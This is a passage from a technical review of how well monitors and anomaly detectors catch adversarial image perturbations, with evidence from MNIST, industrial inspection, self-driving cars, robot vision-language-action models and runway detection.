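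The poor results may partly reflect the thresholds, which Ferreira and colleagues set without any examples of unusual images, as an engineer preparing for unknown attacks would have to. For ODIN, they used the lowest confidence found on the training images. A badly placed threshold can leave a monitor doing no better than chance even when its scores are informative, so the benchmark tests these monitors as configured more than the signals they use.

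It also measures threat detection rather than error detection, so the result shows that the monitors didn't recognise FGSM images, but not whether they failed on the same images as the classifier. The harm from the monitors is clearer on unaltered traffic signs, where they cancelled so many correct answers that the coefficient for the labels fell from 0.96 with LeNet alone to between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor.

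### When the monitor is a separate network

A monitor can also ask a second network for its opinion and raise an alarm if the two disagree. Let g be the gradient of the classifier's loss and h the gradient of the second network's loss. An FGSM perturbation computed from g changes the second network's loss by about

ε Σ hᵢ · sign(gᵢ).

If the signs of the two gradients agree on a share q of the pixels, and agreement doesn't depend on the size of the entries, the sum is (2q − 1) · ε Σ|hᵢ|. When q is 0.6, the perturbation is a fifth as effective against the second network as a direct attack, so it needs an ε about five times as large to fool that network. When q is 0.5, the effects cancel and the perturbation works no better than random noise. Joint failure should therefore become more common as ε grows, but it should require a larger ε than the classifier's own errors do.

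The transfer between Inception networks that Kurakin and colleagues measured fits this pattern, since a larger ε increased the attack's success much more against the second network than against the first. An undetected error also requires both networks to give the same wrong label, because the monitor still raises an alarm if their wrong labels differ.

Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) built such a monitor for MNIST in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*. The classifier was LeNet, and the second network was a triplet network, which learns from groups of three images to place digits of the same class close together and others further apart. It classifies a digit by comparing its position with those of 50 randomly chosen training examples from each class. The monitor raises an alarm if the probabilities that the two networks give to LeNet's answer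 differ by at least 0.4.

With FGSM at ε = 0.3, 1,060 of the images made for LeNet also fooled the triplet network. The monitor still flagged about 93% of these and missed only 70. It flagged them because the two networks didn't agree closely enough on the same wrong digit, so the classifier and the monitor were partly independent.

This is weak evidence for present-day systems. MNIST is an easy dataset, and FGSM was unusually ineffective here. It fooled LeNet on fewer than a fifth of the digits, whereas at the same ε it fooled the PyTorch tutorial's network on most digits. The monitor also flagged about 9% of clean digits, many times LeNet's own error rate.

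Adam and colleagues trained 16 pairs of LeNet networks, half to have parallel gradients and half to have perpendicular ones. Under an iterative attack, the median share of successful attacks that also meaningfully transferred to the other network was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore fail almost always together or nearly independently. Using a different architecture or training method helps only to the extent that it changes the gradients.

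Adam and colleagues also ran a monitor-aware attack and concluded that fewer than 7% of its images got past both parts of their system. They subtracted the monitor's accuracy, 63.5%, from the attack's success rate, about 70%. But this difference is only the minimum share of images that could have got past both. If the accuracy covers all the attacked images, the monitor missed 36.5% of them, so the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 36.5%.

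### Anomaly detectors as the target

In industrial inspection, the anomaly detector is often the whole system. It learns from pictures of flawless products and scores each new picture by how likely it is to show a defect. Researchers have attacked these detectors directly, with no classifier involved. Their results show how vulnerable a monitor is to an attack aimed at it, but not whether an attack on a classifier would also fool the monitor.

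The attacks try to make flawless products look defective and defective ones look flawless. Because the scores of both groups shift, the AUROC can fall far below 0.5. Suppose a flawless product scores 1, a defective one scores 3, and an attack can shift each score by 1.5. Attacking both reverses their order, with the flawless product at 2.5 and the defective one at 1.5. An attacker who could alter only the defective product's image would lower its score to 1.5, still above the flawless product's score of 1. An AUROC near zero therefore overstates what an attacker who can alter only one group could achieve.

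The table shows results on MVTec AD, a standard collection of images of 15 kinds of objects and surfaces. The results at 2/255 come from *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (Cao, Lin and Chen, 2024). *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of PatchCore, GLASS and its own detector, also called PatchGuard. The few-shot results come from *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025), whose detector needs only a few images of flawless products, four in these tests.

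| Detector | ε | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA, ordinary | 2/255 | 0.992 | 0.002 |
| FastFlow, ordinary | 2/255 | 0.985 | 0.023 |
| AdvRAD, hardened | 2/255 | 0.939 | 0.811 |
| PatchCore, ordinary | 8/255 | 0.991 | 0.039 |
| GLASS, ordinary | 8/255 | 0.999 | 0.067 |
| GLASS, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 0.842 | 0.267 |
| PatchGuard, hardened | 8/255 | 0.881 | 0.711 |
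| Few-shot, ordinary | 8/255 | 0.975 | 0.258 |
| Few-shot, hardened, 20-step PGD | 8/255 | 0.977 | 0.762 |
| Few-shot, hardened, strongest attack | 8/255 | 0.977 | 0.671 |
| Few-shot, hardened, 20-step PGD | 16/255 | 0.979 | 0.670 |

Ordinary detectors that are almost perfect on clean images rank nearly every pair wrongly under a perturbation of 2/255. Most of their results are already about as low as they can go, so the results at 8/255 add little. The ordinary few-shot detector seems more robust, but Khan and Krawczyk could attack its score only through an approximation, and a more exact attack might have lowered the result further.

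The hardened detectors decline gradually as the perturbation size grows. Under 20-step PGD, the few-shot detector's score fell from 0.98 without an attack to 0.76 at 8/255 and 0.67 at 16/255. The strongest attack lowered it to close to 0.67 at just 8/255. On VisA, a collection of 12 kinds of objects, the same detector fell to 0.543 at 16/255, which is close to chance.

If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch only about 15% of defects at an AUROC of 0.671, compared with about 88% at 0.977.

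#### Why hardening is difficult

One defence is to clean the image before it reaches the detector. Cao and colleagues tried this on CFA with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images. Light cleaning left too much of the perturbation, while heavier cleaning also erased the defects. The best average AUROC under attack was 0.532, and the cleaning needed to reach it lowered AUROC on unattacked images from 0.992 to 0.787.

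Their detector, AdvRAD, uses this failure. It adds noise to the picture, lets the diffusion model rebuild it and scores the difference between the two. A defect disappears from the rebuilt picture and leaves a large difference, whereas the perturbation adds little because it is small. Under attack, AdvRAD kept an AUROC of 0.996 on metal grids but only 0.389 on cables. On VisA, its AUROC fell from 0.963 to 0.813 under PGD, and to 0.739 when the attack accounted for the detector's random noise.

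Adversarial training, the most successful defence for classifiers, works poorly for anomaly detectors because their training data usually contains no defects. The network learns to handle attacked pictures of flawless products, but not attacked pictures of defective ones. Nafez and colleagues found that six leading detectors still scored below 0.27 on MVTec AD after adversarial training. PatchGuard avoids this problem by distorting parts of normal pictures to create artificial defects, then training on attacked versions of both the normal and distorted pictures.

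The hardened few-shot detector instead scores several slightly shifted copies of a picture, takes the median score, and uses a small network to correct the features. Under PGD at 8/255, its AUROC rose from 0.651 with one reference picture to 0.826 with eight.

Small differences in score between hardened detectors are a poor basis for choosing between them. When Khan and Krawczyk reran PatchGuard, they obtained 0.927 on clean images and 0.683 under attack, compared with 0.881 and 0.711 in the original paper. The ranking also changes with the dataset. Their few-shot detector did better than PatchGuard on MVTec AD under PGD, but worse on VisA, where it scored 0.618 and PatchGuard scored 0.758.

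None of these tests included a case where such a detector ran alongside a classifier and the attacker targeted only the classifier. To fool the detector as well, the perturbation would have to transfer to the detector's features, and the near-zero scores above don't predict how often that would happen.

### Robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Monitor-aware attacks have defeated many detectors that looked strong against classifier-only attacks. A result Florian Tramèr proved in 2021 helps explain why robust detectors are hard to build.

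Take a classifier with a monitor and call an image safe if the classifier labels it correctly, the monitor is silent on it, and no perturbation up to ε produces a wrong label without an alarm. Tramèr showed that if a share p of images is safe in this sense, one can build a classifier without a monitor whose robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least p. The new classifier works as follows:

1. It receives an image z, which an attacker may have changed by up to ε/2.
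2. It searches all images within ε/2 of z for one on which the monitor is silent.
3. It returns the original classifier's label for the image it found.

The search always succeeds for a safe image, because the original is within ε/2 of z and the monitor does not flag it. The search may return a different image, but that image is also within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of the original. Since the monitor does not flag the returned image, its label must be correct.

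The argument also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a monitor can raise an alarm whenever the classifier would give a different label to some image within ε/2 of the input. Suppose an attacker changes an image by up to ε and the monitor raises no alarm. The image halfway between the original and the attacked version is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier must give all three the same, correct label.

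This gives a way to judge ambitious claims. Suppose a paper reports that its monitored classifier is safe on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 16/255. If that were true, a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 90% at 8/255 would also exist, but the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard reaches only about 75%. The claim could be true, but it is more likely that the paper's tests used a weak attack.

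The proof leaves open whether detection might be easier than classification in practice, because the search in step 2 is far too large to carry out. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour image and a search distance of 8/255, the number of candidate images has nearly 3,800 digits. A fast and robust detector could therefore exist even if nobody can build a fast and robust classifier. The perturbation sizes on the two sides of the equivalence also differ by a factor of two, which is a large gap where robust accuracy falls steeply with ε.

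The proof also does not limit how well a monitor can do against classifier-only attacks. Tramèr's definition of a safe image covers every perturbation up to ε, including those that only a monitor-aware attacker would look for. A monitor could therefore detect every FGSM and PGD image computed against the classifier and still leave no image safe under this definition.

A monitor that uses a second sensor is also consistent with the result. If the attacker can change only the camera image, the search keeps the second sensor's reading fixed, and the resulting classifier also uses that reading. The classifier's robustness can then come from information that isn't in the camera image.

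## Evidence from driving, robot and aircraft perception

A benchmark attack succeeds if the classifier returns a wrong label. In a vehicle or robot, software processes each camera image before the network receives it, and the network's output passes through tracking, planning and control before it affects the machine's motion. The effect of a perturbation of a given ε can shrink or grow at each of these stages.

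### From the camera to the network

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, attacked a small self-driving car whose software prepares images in a typical way, keeping the lower half of a 640 by 480 pixel image, shrinking it to 224 by 224 and normalising the values. Shrinking merges almost three pixels in each row into one. If the software averages them, an attack that raises one pixel by 8 grey levels and lowers its neighbour by 8 largely cancels out, while an attack that raises all three by 8 keeps its full strength. An attacker who knows these steps can compute the gradient through them and choose a pattern that survives.

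Other steps strengthen a perturbation. Software that brightens a dark part of the picture fourfold turns a change of 2 grey levels into one of 8. But JPEG compression discards fine detail, so it tends to weaken fine-grained perturbations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest light compression as a defence but didn't test it.

Networks also differ in how much a disturbance in the input changes their output. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, compared three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. The same random noise in the images changed the most sensitive model's movement commands about eight times as much as the least sensitive model's. They attribute the low sensitivity partly to preprocessing that dampens the noise.

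Experiments rarely test these effects on adversarial perturbations, because researchers usually add the perturbation late in the pipeline. Nguyen and colleagues added theirs after shrinking and normalising the images. Al Islam and El-Wakeel (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a car that sends JPEG images to a server, and altered them there, after compression. Their results therefore apply to an attacker inside the software. Trinh and colleagues likewise caution that failure under PGD shows sensitivity to small visual changes, not that the same perturbation would work in the physical world.

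### How long an error lasts

A single wrong output may do no harm if the next image corrects it. At 15 metres per second and 20 images per second, a car travels 0.75 metres between images, but 15 metres during an error that lasts a second. Tracking software may also ignore an object until it has appeared in several images in a row. Nguyen and colleagues cite 2023 work by Wang and colleagues, in which attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could still leave a complete driving system's behaviour unaffected.

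An attack that has to work across many images also gives a monitor more chances to detect it. If a monitor missed 70% of attacked images and its misses were independent, it would miss ten in a row only 2.8% of the time. But if false alarms were also independent, a 5% rate per image would produce at least one false alarm in 40% of clean ten-image sequences. Consecutive images look alike, so misses and false alarms tend to come in runs, and both effects are weaker in practice.

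### Detection errors and driving errors

Al Islam and El-Wakeel attacked YOLOv8, a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them. They trained it on pictures taken by a small model car and measured its precision, the share of reported objects that are real, and its recall, the share of real objects that it reports. Both fell steadily as the perturbation size ε rose from 0.01 to 0.04. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

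| Attack at ε = 0.04 | Precision | Recall | Found, per 100 real objects | False objects, per 100 real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.68 | 68 | 25 |
| FGSM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 46 | 75 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.22 | 0.15 | 15 | 53 |

FGSM tripled the number of false objects, while PGD mostly hid real ones. These errors have different consequences, since a car may brake for an object that isn't there but drive past a stop sign it has missed. The paper equates 0.04 with 8/255, but 0.04 is about 10/255.

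The car also drove laps on a track with three stop signs, and it missed all three when the connection to the server had a 150-millisecond delay. The published driving results cover only network delay and lost data, not FGSM or PGD, so the study links ε to detection errors but not to driving. It also includes no monitor.

Nguyen and colleagues measured a vehicle's response to FGSM. Their network, a ResNet-18, predicts the point on the road to steer towards. In each of ten trials, the vehicle drove normally for five seconds and then under attack for eight seconds. The average steering deviation was 0.018 in normal driving and 0.272 under FGSM.

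The experiment used a single, very large ε of 1 after normalisation, which is about 57 grey levels, or seven times the usual limit of 8/255. Random noise of unstated strength caused a deviation of 0.196, so much of the effect may not depend on the attack's choice of direction. PGD caused a larger deviation of 0.419, but its ten steps of 0.01 could move a pixel only about 6 grey levels from a random starting point, so most of its perturbation was also random noise.

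Nguyen and colleagues describe the frame rate under FGSM as approximately unchanged, but their results table shows a drop of 21.1%. PGD lowered the frame rate by 68.5%. The car's own computer calculated the attacks, which slowed the driving software. They propose using such slowdowns as a warning sign. Such a monitor would detect the computation rather than the perturbation, so an attacker could avoid it by preparing the images on another machine. They did not build or test a monitor, and they acknowledge that steering deviation doesn't measure lane departures or collisions.

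### Driving scores under intermittent attack

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) measured complete drives in the CARLA simulator, where each decision changes what the cameras record next. It tested attacks on two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a busy 1,130-metre route. One attack uses a substitute network to compute a perturbation that adds faint "ghost" objects to the camera images, within a limit of 4 or 8, presumably in grey levels. The study didn't test FGSM.

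The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. The factor is 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.7 for running a red light. A system that finishes the route but hits two vehicles and a fixed object scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.65 = 23.4. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.2.

| System | ε | Every image attacked | Every 4th image | Every 11th image |
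|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 |
| Transfuser | 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 |
| Interfuser | 4 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Interfuser | 8 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |

Sahu and colleagues conclude that this attack becomes more effective as ε grows, but only three of the six comparisons in the table show this trend. Two show no change, and in the sixth the larger perturbation did much less harm. Each score probably comes from a single drive, because the values match what a whole number of violations would produce. A single collision changes a score by 40%, so chance could explain much of the pattern.

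An attack doesn't have to alter every image to succeed. Transfuser still had a collision when only every 11th image was attacked, which at 20 images per second is about two attacks per second. Transfuser also uses a laser scanner, which the attack didn't alter. The scanner didn't prevent the collisions, because the network merges the scanner data with the camera images instead of using it as a separate check.

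Attacks that change a network's output can even improve the measured outcome. Interfuser scored 74.2 without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Under one setting of a simulated electromagnetic attack, it finished the route without a violation and scored 100. Trinh and colleagues saw a similar effect in a robot model that picked up a drinks can in only 10% of attempts. FGSM raised its success rate by 28 percentage points, apparently by disrupting the behaviour that had made it fail.

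### A monitor that improves as ε grows

Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, tested a monitor on street scenes across a wide range of ε. Their network both assigns every pixel to a class, such as road or car, and estimates the distance to every point. One shared part of the network processes the image, and separate parts then produce the two outputs.

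The edge of a car should appear at about the same place in the image, the class map and the distance map. The monitor uses this in three steps:

1. It extracts the edges from all three.
2. It compares them in pairs with a standard measure of structural similarity.
3. It raises an alarm if at least two of the three similarities fall below their thresholds.

Klingner and colleagues set the thresholds so that 5% of clean images trigger an alarm. They also trained the network to produce consistent edges on clean images, which made inconsistencies easier to detect. The table shows the percentage of altered images that the monitor detected in two street-scene datasets, KITTI and Cityscapes.

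| Images and perturbation | ε = 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, FGSM | 6 | 11 | 42 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| KITTI, PGD | 6 | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 | 91 |
| KITTI, random noise | 6 | 12 | 49 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes, FGSM | 9 | 43 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes, PGD | 10 | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Cityscapes, random noise | 11 | 49 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

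Here ε is the root-mean-square change in pixel values, evidently in grey levels. For FGSM, this equals the largest change to any pixel value unless pixel values are clipped. At ε = 1, the monitor flagged attacked images hardly more often than clean ones. It then went from missing most FGSM-attacked images to detecting nearly all of them within a fourfold increase in ε.

The monitor detected random noise about as well as FGSM perturbations of the same size, although random noise usually harms the network's outputs less. It therefore responds to disturbed images in general, and an alarm doesn't show that the outputs are badly wrong. A simpler monitor based on the network's confidence also improved as ε increased. Under FGSM on Cityscapes, it detected 10% of images at ε = 1, 50% at 4 and 92% at 8.

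On the same KITTI images, the network became less accurate at both tasks as ε grew. Klingner and colleagues point out that PGD at ε of 4 or less can fool the network to a large degree without triggering the monitor. They conclude that the network only has to withstand perturbations up to a limit between 4 and 8, since the monitor reliably detects anything larger. Their KITTI results don't fully support this, because at ε = 8 the monitor still missed 29% of PGD images and 88% of images in which random pixels had turned black or white.

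Klingner and colleagues also tried a monitor-aware attack that rewarded consistent edges, and detection barely changed. The attack used a smooth substitute for the monitor's actual calculation, so a better attack might succeed. They measured accuracy and detection on the same images but didn't report how often a large error and a missing alarm coincided, and they didn't test driving.

### A monitor that does not

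DeepThinkVLA, one of the robot models tested, writes a short plan before it moves. Trinh and colleagues, who ran the tests, built a monitor that scores each plan for consistency. Half of the score depends on whether the plan names the same object as the instruction. The rest depends on the direction of movement, the state of the gripper and whether the plan is a well-formed sentence.

The table shows the results for FGSM. Action deviation is the average change in the robot's movement command. An episode is one simulated attempt at a task, and the last column gives the share of attacked episodes that the monitor flagged at a false alarm rate of 10%.

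| ε | Action deviation | Task success | Monitor's AUROC | Episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.52 | 86.2% | 0.673 | 28% |
| 4/255 | 0.65 | 75.0% | 0.617 | 24% |
| 8/255 | 0.82 | 55.8% | 0.551 | 19% |
| 16/255 | 0.93 | 41.5% | 0.692 | 36% |
| 32/255 | 1.03 | 25.8% | 0.637 | 38% |

Without an attack, the model succeeded in 93.0% of episodes. As ε grew, its movements changed more and it failed more often, but the monitor's AUROC stayed between 0.55 and 0.69 with no steady trend. The monitor was weakest at 8/255, where the robot already failed in 44% of episodes. These columns don't all come from the same episodes. The success rates cover four groups of tasks, while the clean episodes used to assess the monitor came from only two.

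#### Why consistency need not fall

A consistency monitor responds only to the difference between two outputs. If an attack makes a bowl appear 5 centimetres too far left, the robot plans to move left and its arm moves left, so the plan and the movement agree. They still agree if a larger ε shifts the bowl's apparent position by 10 centimetres. In general, if the attack shifts one output by a and the other by b, the monitor's signal depends on a − b, which can stay near zero while both a and b grow.

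According to Trinh and colleagues, the plan and the movement tend to shift together because both come from the same disturbed internal representation of the image. They also infer that an attack can change the average consistency score by at most 1 − 0.867 = 0.133, since the average on clean episodes was 0.867. That limit applies only to increases, because an attack that made plans inconsistent could lower the score to zero, a change of 0.867. The better evidence is their measurement that no level of FGSM or random noise shifted the average by more than 0.022.

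A shared representation can't be the whole explanation, because Klingner and colleagues' network also computes both of its outputs from one. But their monitor compares the outputs with the image, whose real edges hardly move under a small perturbation. On Cityscapes, a version that compared only the distance map with the image detected 97% of FGSM attacks at ε = 4, nearly as many as the full monitor. The comparison covers every pixel, so many small local errors can add up. DeepThinkVLA's monitor relies mostly on one word, the object's name, which the model can take from the instruction, and an attack on the image doesn't change the instruction.

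When Trinh and colleagues directly replaced the object's name in the plan, the monitor's AUROC was 0.996. The monitor is good at detecting the error it was designed for, but an attack on the camera image seldom produces that error.

A signal can also stop growing because the output has already changed as much as it can. RD-VLA, another robot model, refines its decisions through repeated internal calculations and does not produce a written plan. Ten-step PGD reduced its success rate from 89.2% to zero at both ε = 4/255 and ε = 8/255. The average action deviation was 1.51 at 4/255 and 1.54 at 8/255. A monitor that measured this deviation might detect both attacks easily, but its score would hardly depend on ε in this range.

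### A detector for known attacks

Besides attacking driving systems, Sahu and colleagues built a detector, also called AD². It compares images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments to find disagreement between the views and between the moments. It then classifies the latest images as normal or as showing ghost objects, blur caused by sound waves, or coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference.

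AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. The training and test samples came from different routes but contained the same three attacks, so the result doesn't show how the detector would respond to a new attack. Two anomaly detectors that modelled only normal images detected every blurred image but none of the 890 images with ghost objects.

If a test produces no false alarms in 1,780 normal samples, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17% at 95% confidence, even if the samples were independent. At 20 images per second, that would be one false alarm every 30 seconds.

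Sahu and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector. They argue that evading it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, but this argument doesn't cover the ghost objects, which an attacker adds digitally. They also tested AD² on recorded images rather than during the attacked drives. The driving scores and detection rates come from separate experiments, so we can't tell whether an alarm would have come early enough to prevent a collision.

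### Runway detection

For aircraft, Dario and colleagues examine software that finds the runway in camera images during landing. They divide monitors by the threat each one addresses. Some monitors examine the image or the network's features and output. Others, called operational-design-domain monitors, check whether the aircraft is flying under the conditions its designers planned for, such as a certain range of positions, speeds and weather. The stated purpose of their runway experiment is to show the benefits of this division, not to measure the effect of ε.

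The division still helps predict that effect. An operational-design-domain monitor that takes position and speed from the aircraft's instruments gives the same result at every ε, because altering the camera pixels doesn't change its inputs.

Dario and colleagues also describe earlier work that calculates geometric properties of the image from the aircraft's position. A monitor could use this calculation to check whether the network has found the runway where it should be. It would respond to the size of the network's error rather than the size of the perturbation, so it could catch a small perturbation that moves the detected runway far.

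### Alarms and failures in the same episodes

Trinh and colleagues come closest to measuring all three quantities together. For PGD at 8/255, they report alarms and task success for the same 600 DeepThinkVLA episodes, but they don't separately record whether the model misperceived the scene. They take a weighted average of the scores from the plan monitor and an action monitor, which measures how far each movement is from those in clean episodes of the same task.

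The main measure is the share of episodes in which the robot succeeds and no alarm occurs. No combination improved on the 49.8% success rate without a monitor, and none could have, because an alarm can only remove a success from the count. Stopping a robot that was about to fail adds nothing to it.

The published rates are enough to calculate how many failures each version caught. The robot failed in 301 episodes and succeeded in 299.

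| Weight on the plan monitor | Clean episodes flagged | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Undetected failures, share of all attacked episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (action monitor only) | 3.5% | 73 (24%) | 46 (15%) | 38% |
| 0.25 | 9.5% | 166 (55%) | 79 (26%) | 23% |
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 120 (40%) | 46 (15%) | 30% |
| 0.75 | 9.0% | 100 (33%) | 42 (14%) | 34% |
| 1 (plan monitor only) | 3.7% | 19 (6%) | 6 (2%) | 47% |

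Trinh and colleagues rank the plan monitor alone as the best setting, yet it missed 94% of the failures. The version with a weight of 0.25 ranks last by their measure but caught more than half. Its higher false alarm rate explains part of that advantage, but it also caught more failures than the versions with weights of 0.5 and 0.75, which had similar false alarm rates. It would also have stopped the robot in about a quarter of the episodes that were going to succeed, so the better choice depends on how much worse a failure is than an unnecessary stop.

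RD-VLA, by contrast, failed in every episode under the same attack, and the action monitor flagged every failure. Trinh and colleagues see little benefit in this because no successes were left to protect. The detection still matters for safety, however, because RD-VLA had no undetected failures, while DeepThinkVLA, which failed half as often, had undetected failures in 38% of episodes with the same type of monitor. The usefulness of the alarms also depends on how often the monitor flags RD-VLA's clean episodes.
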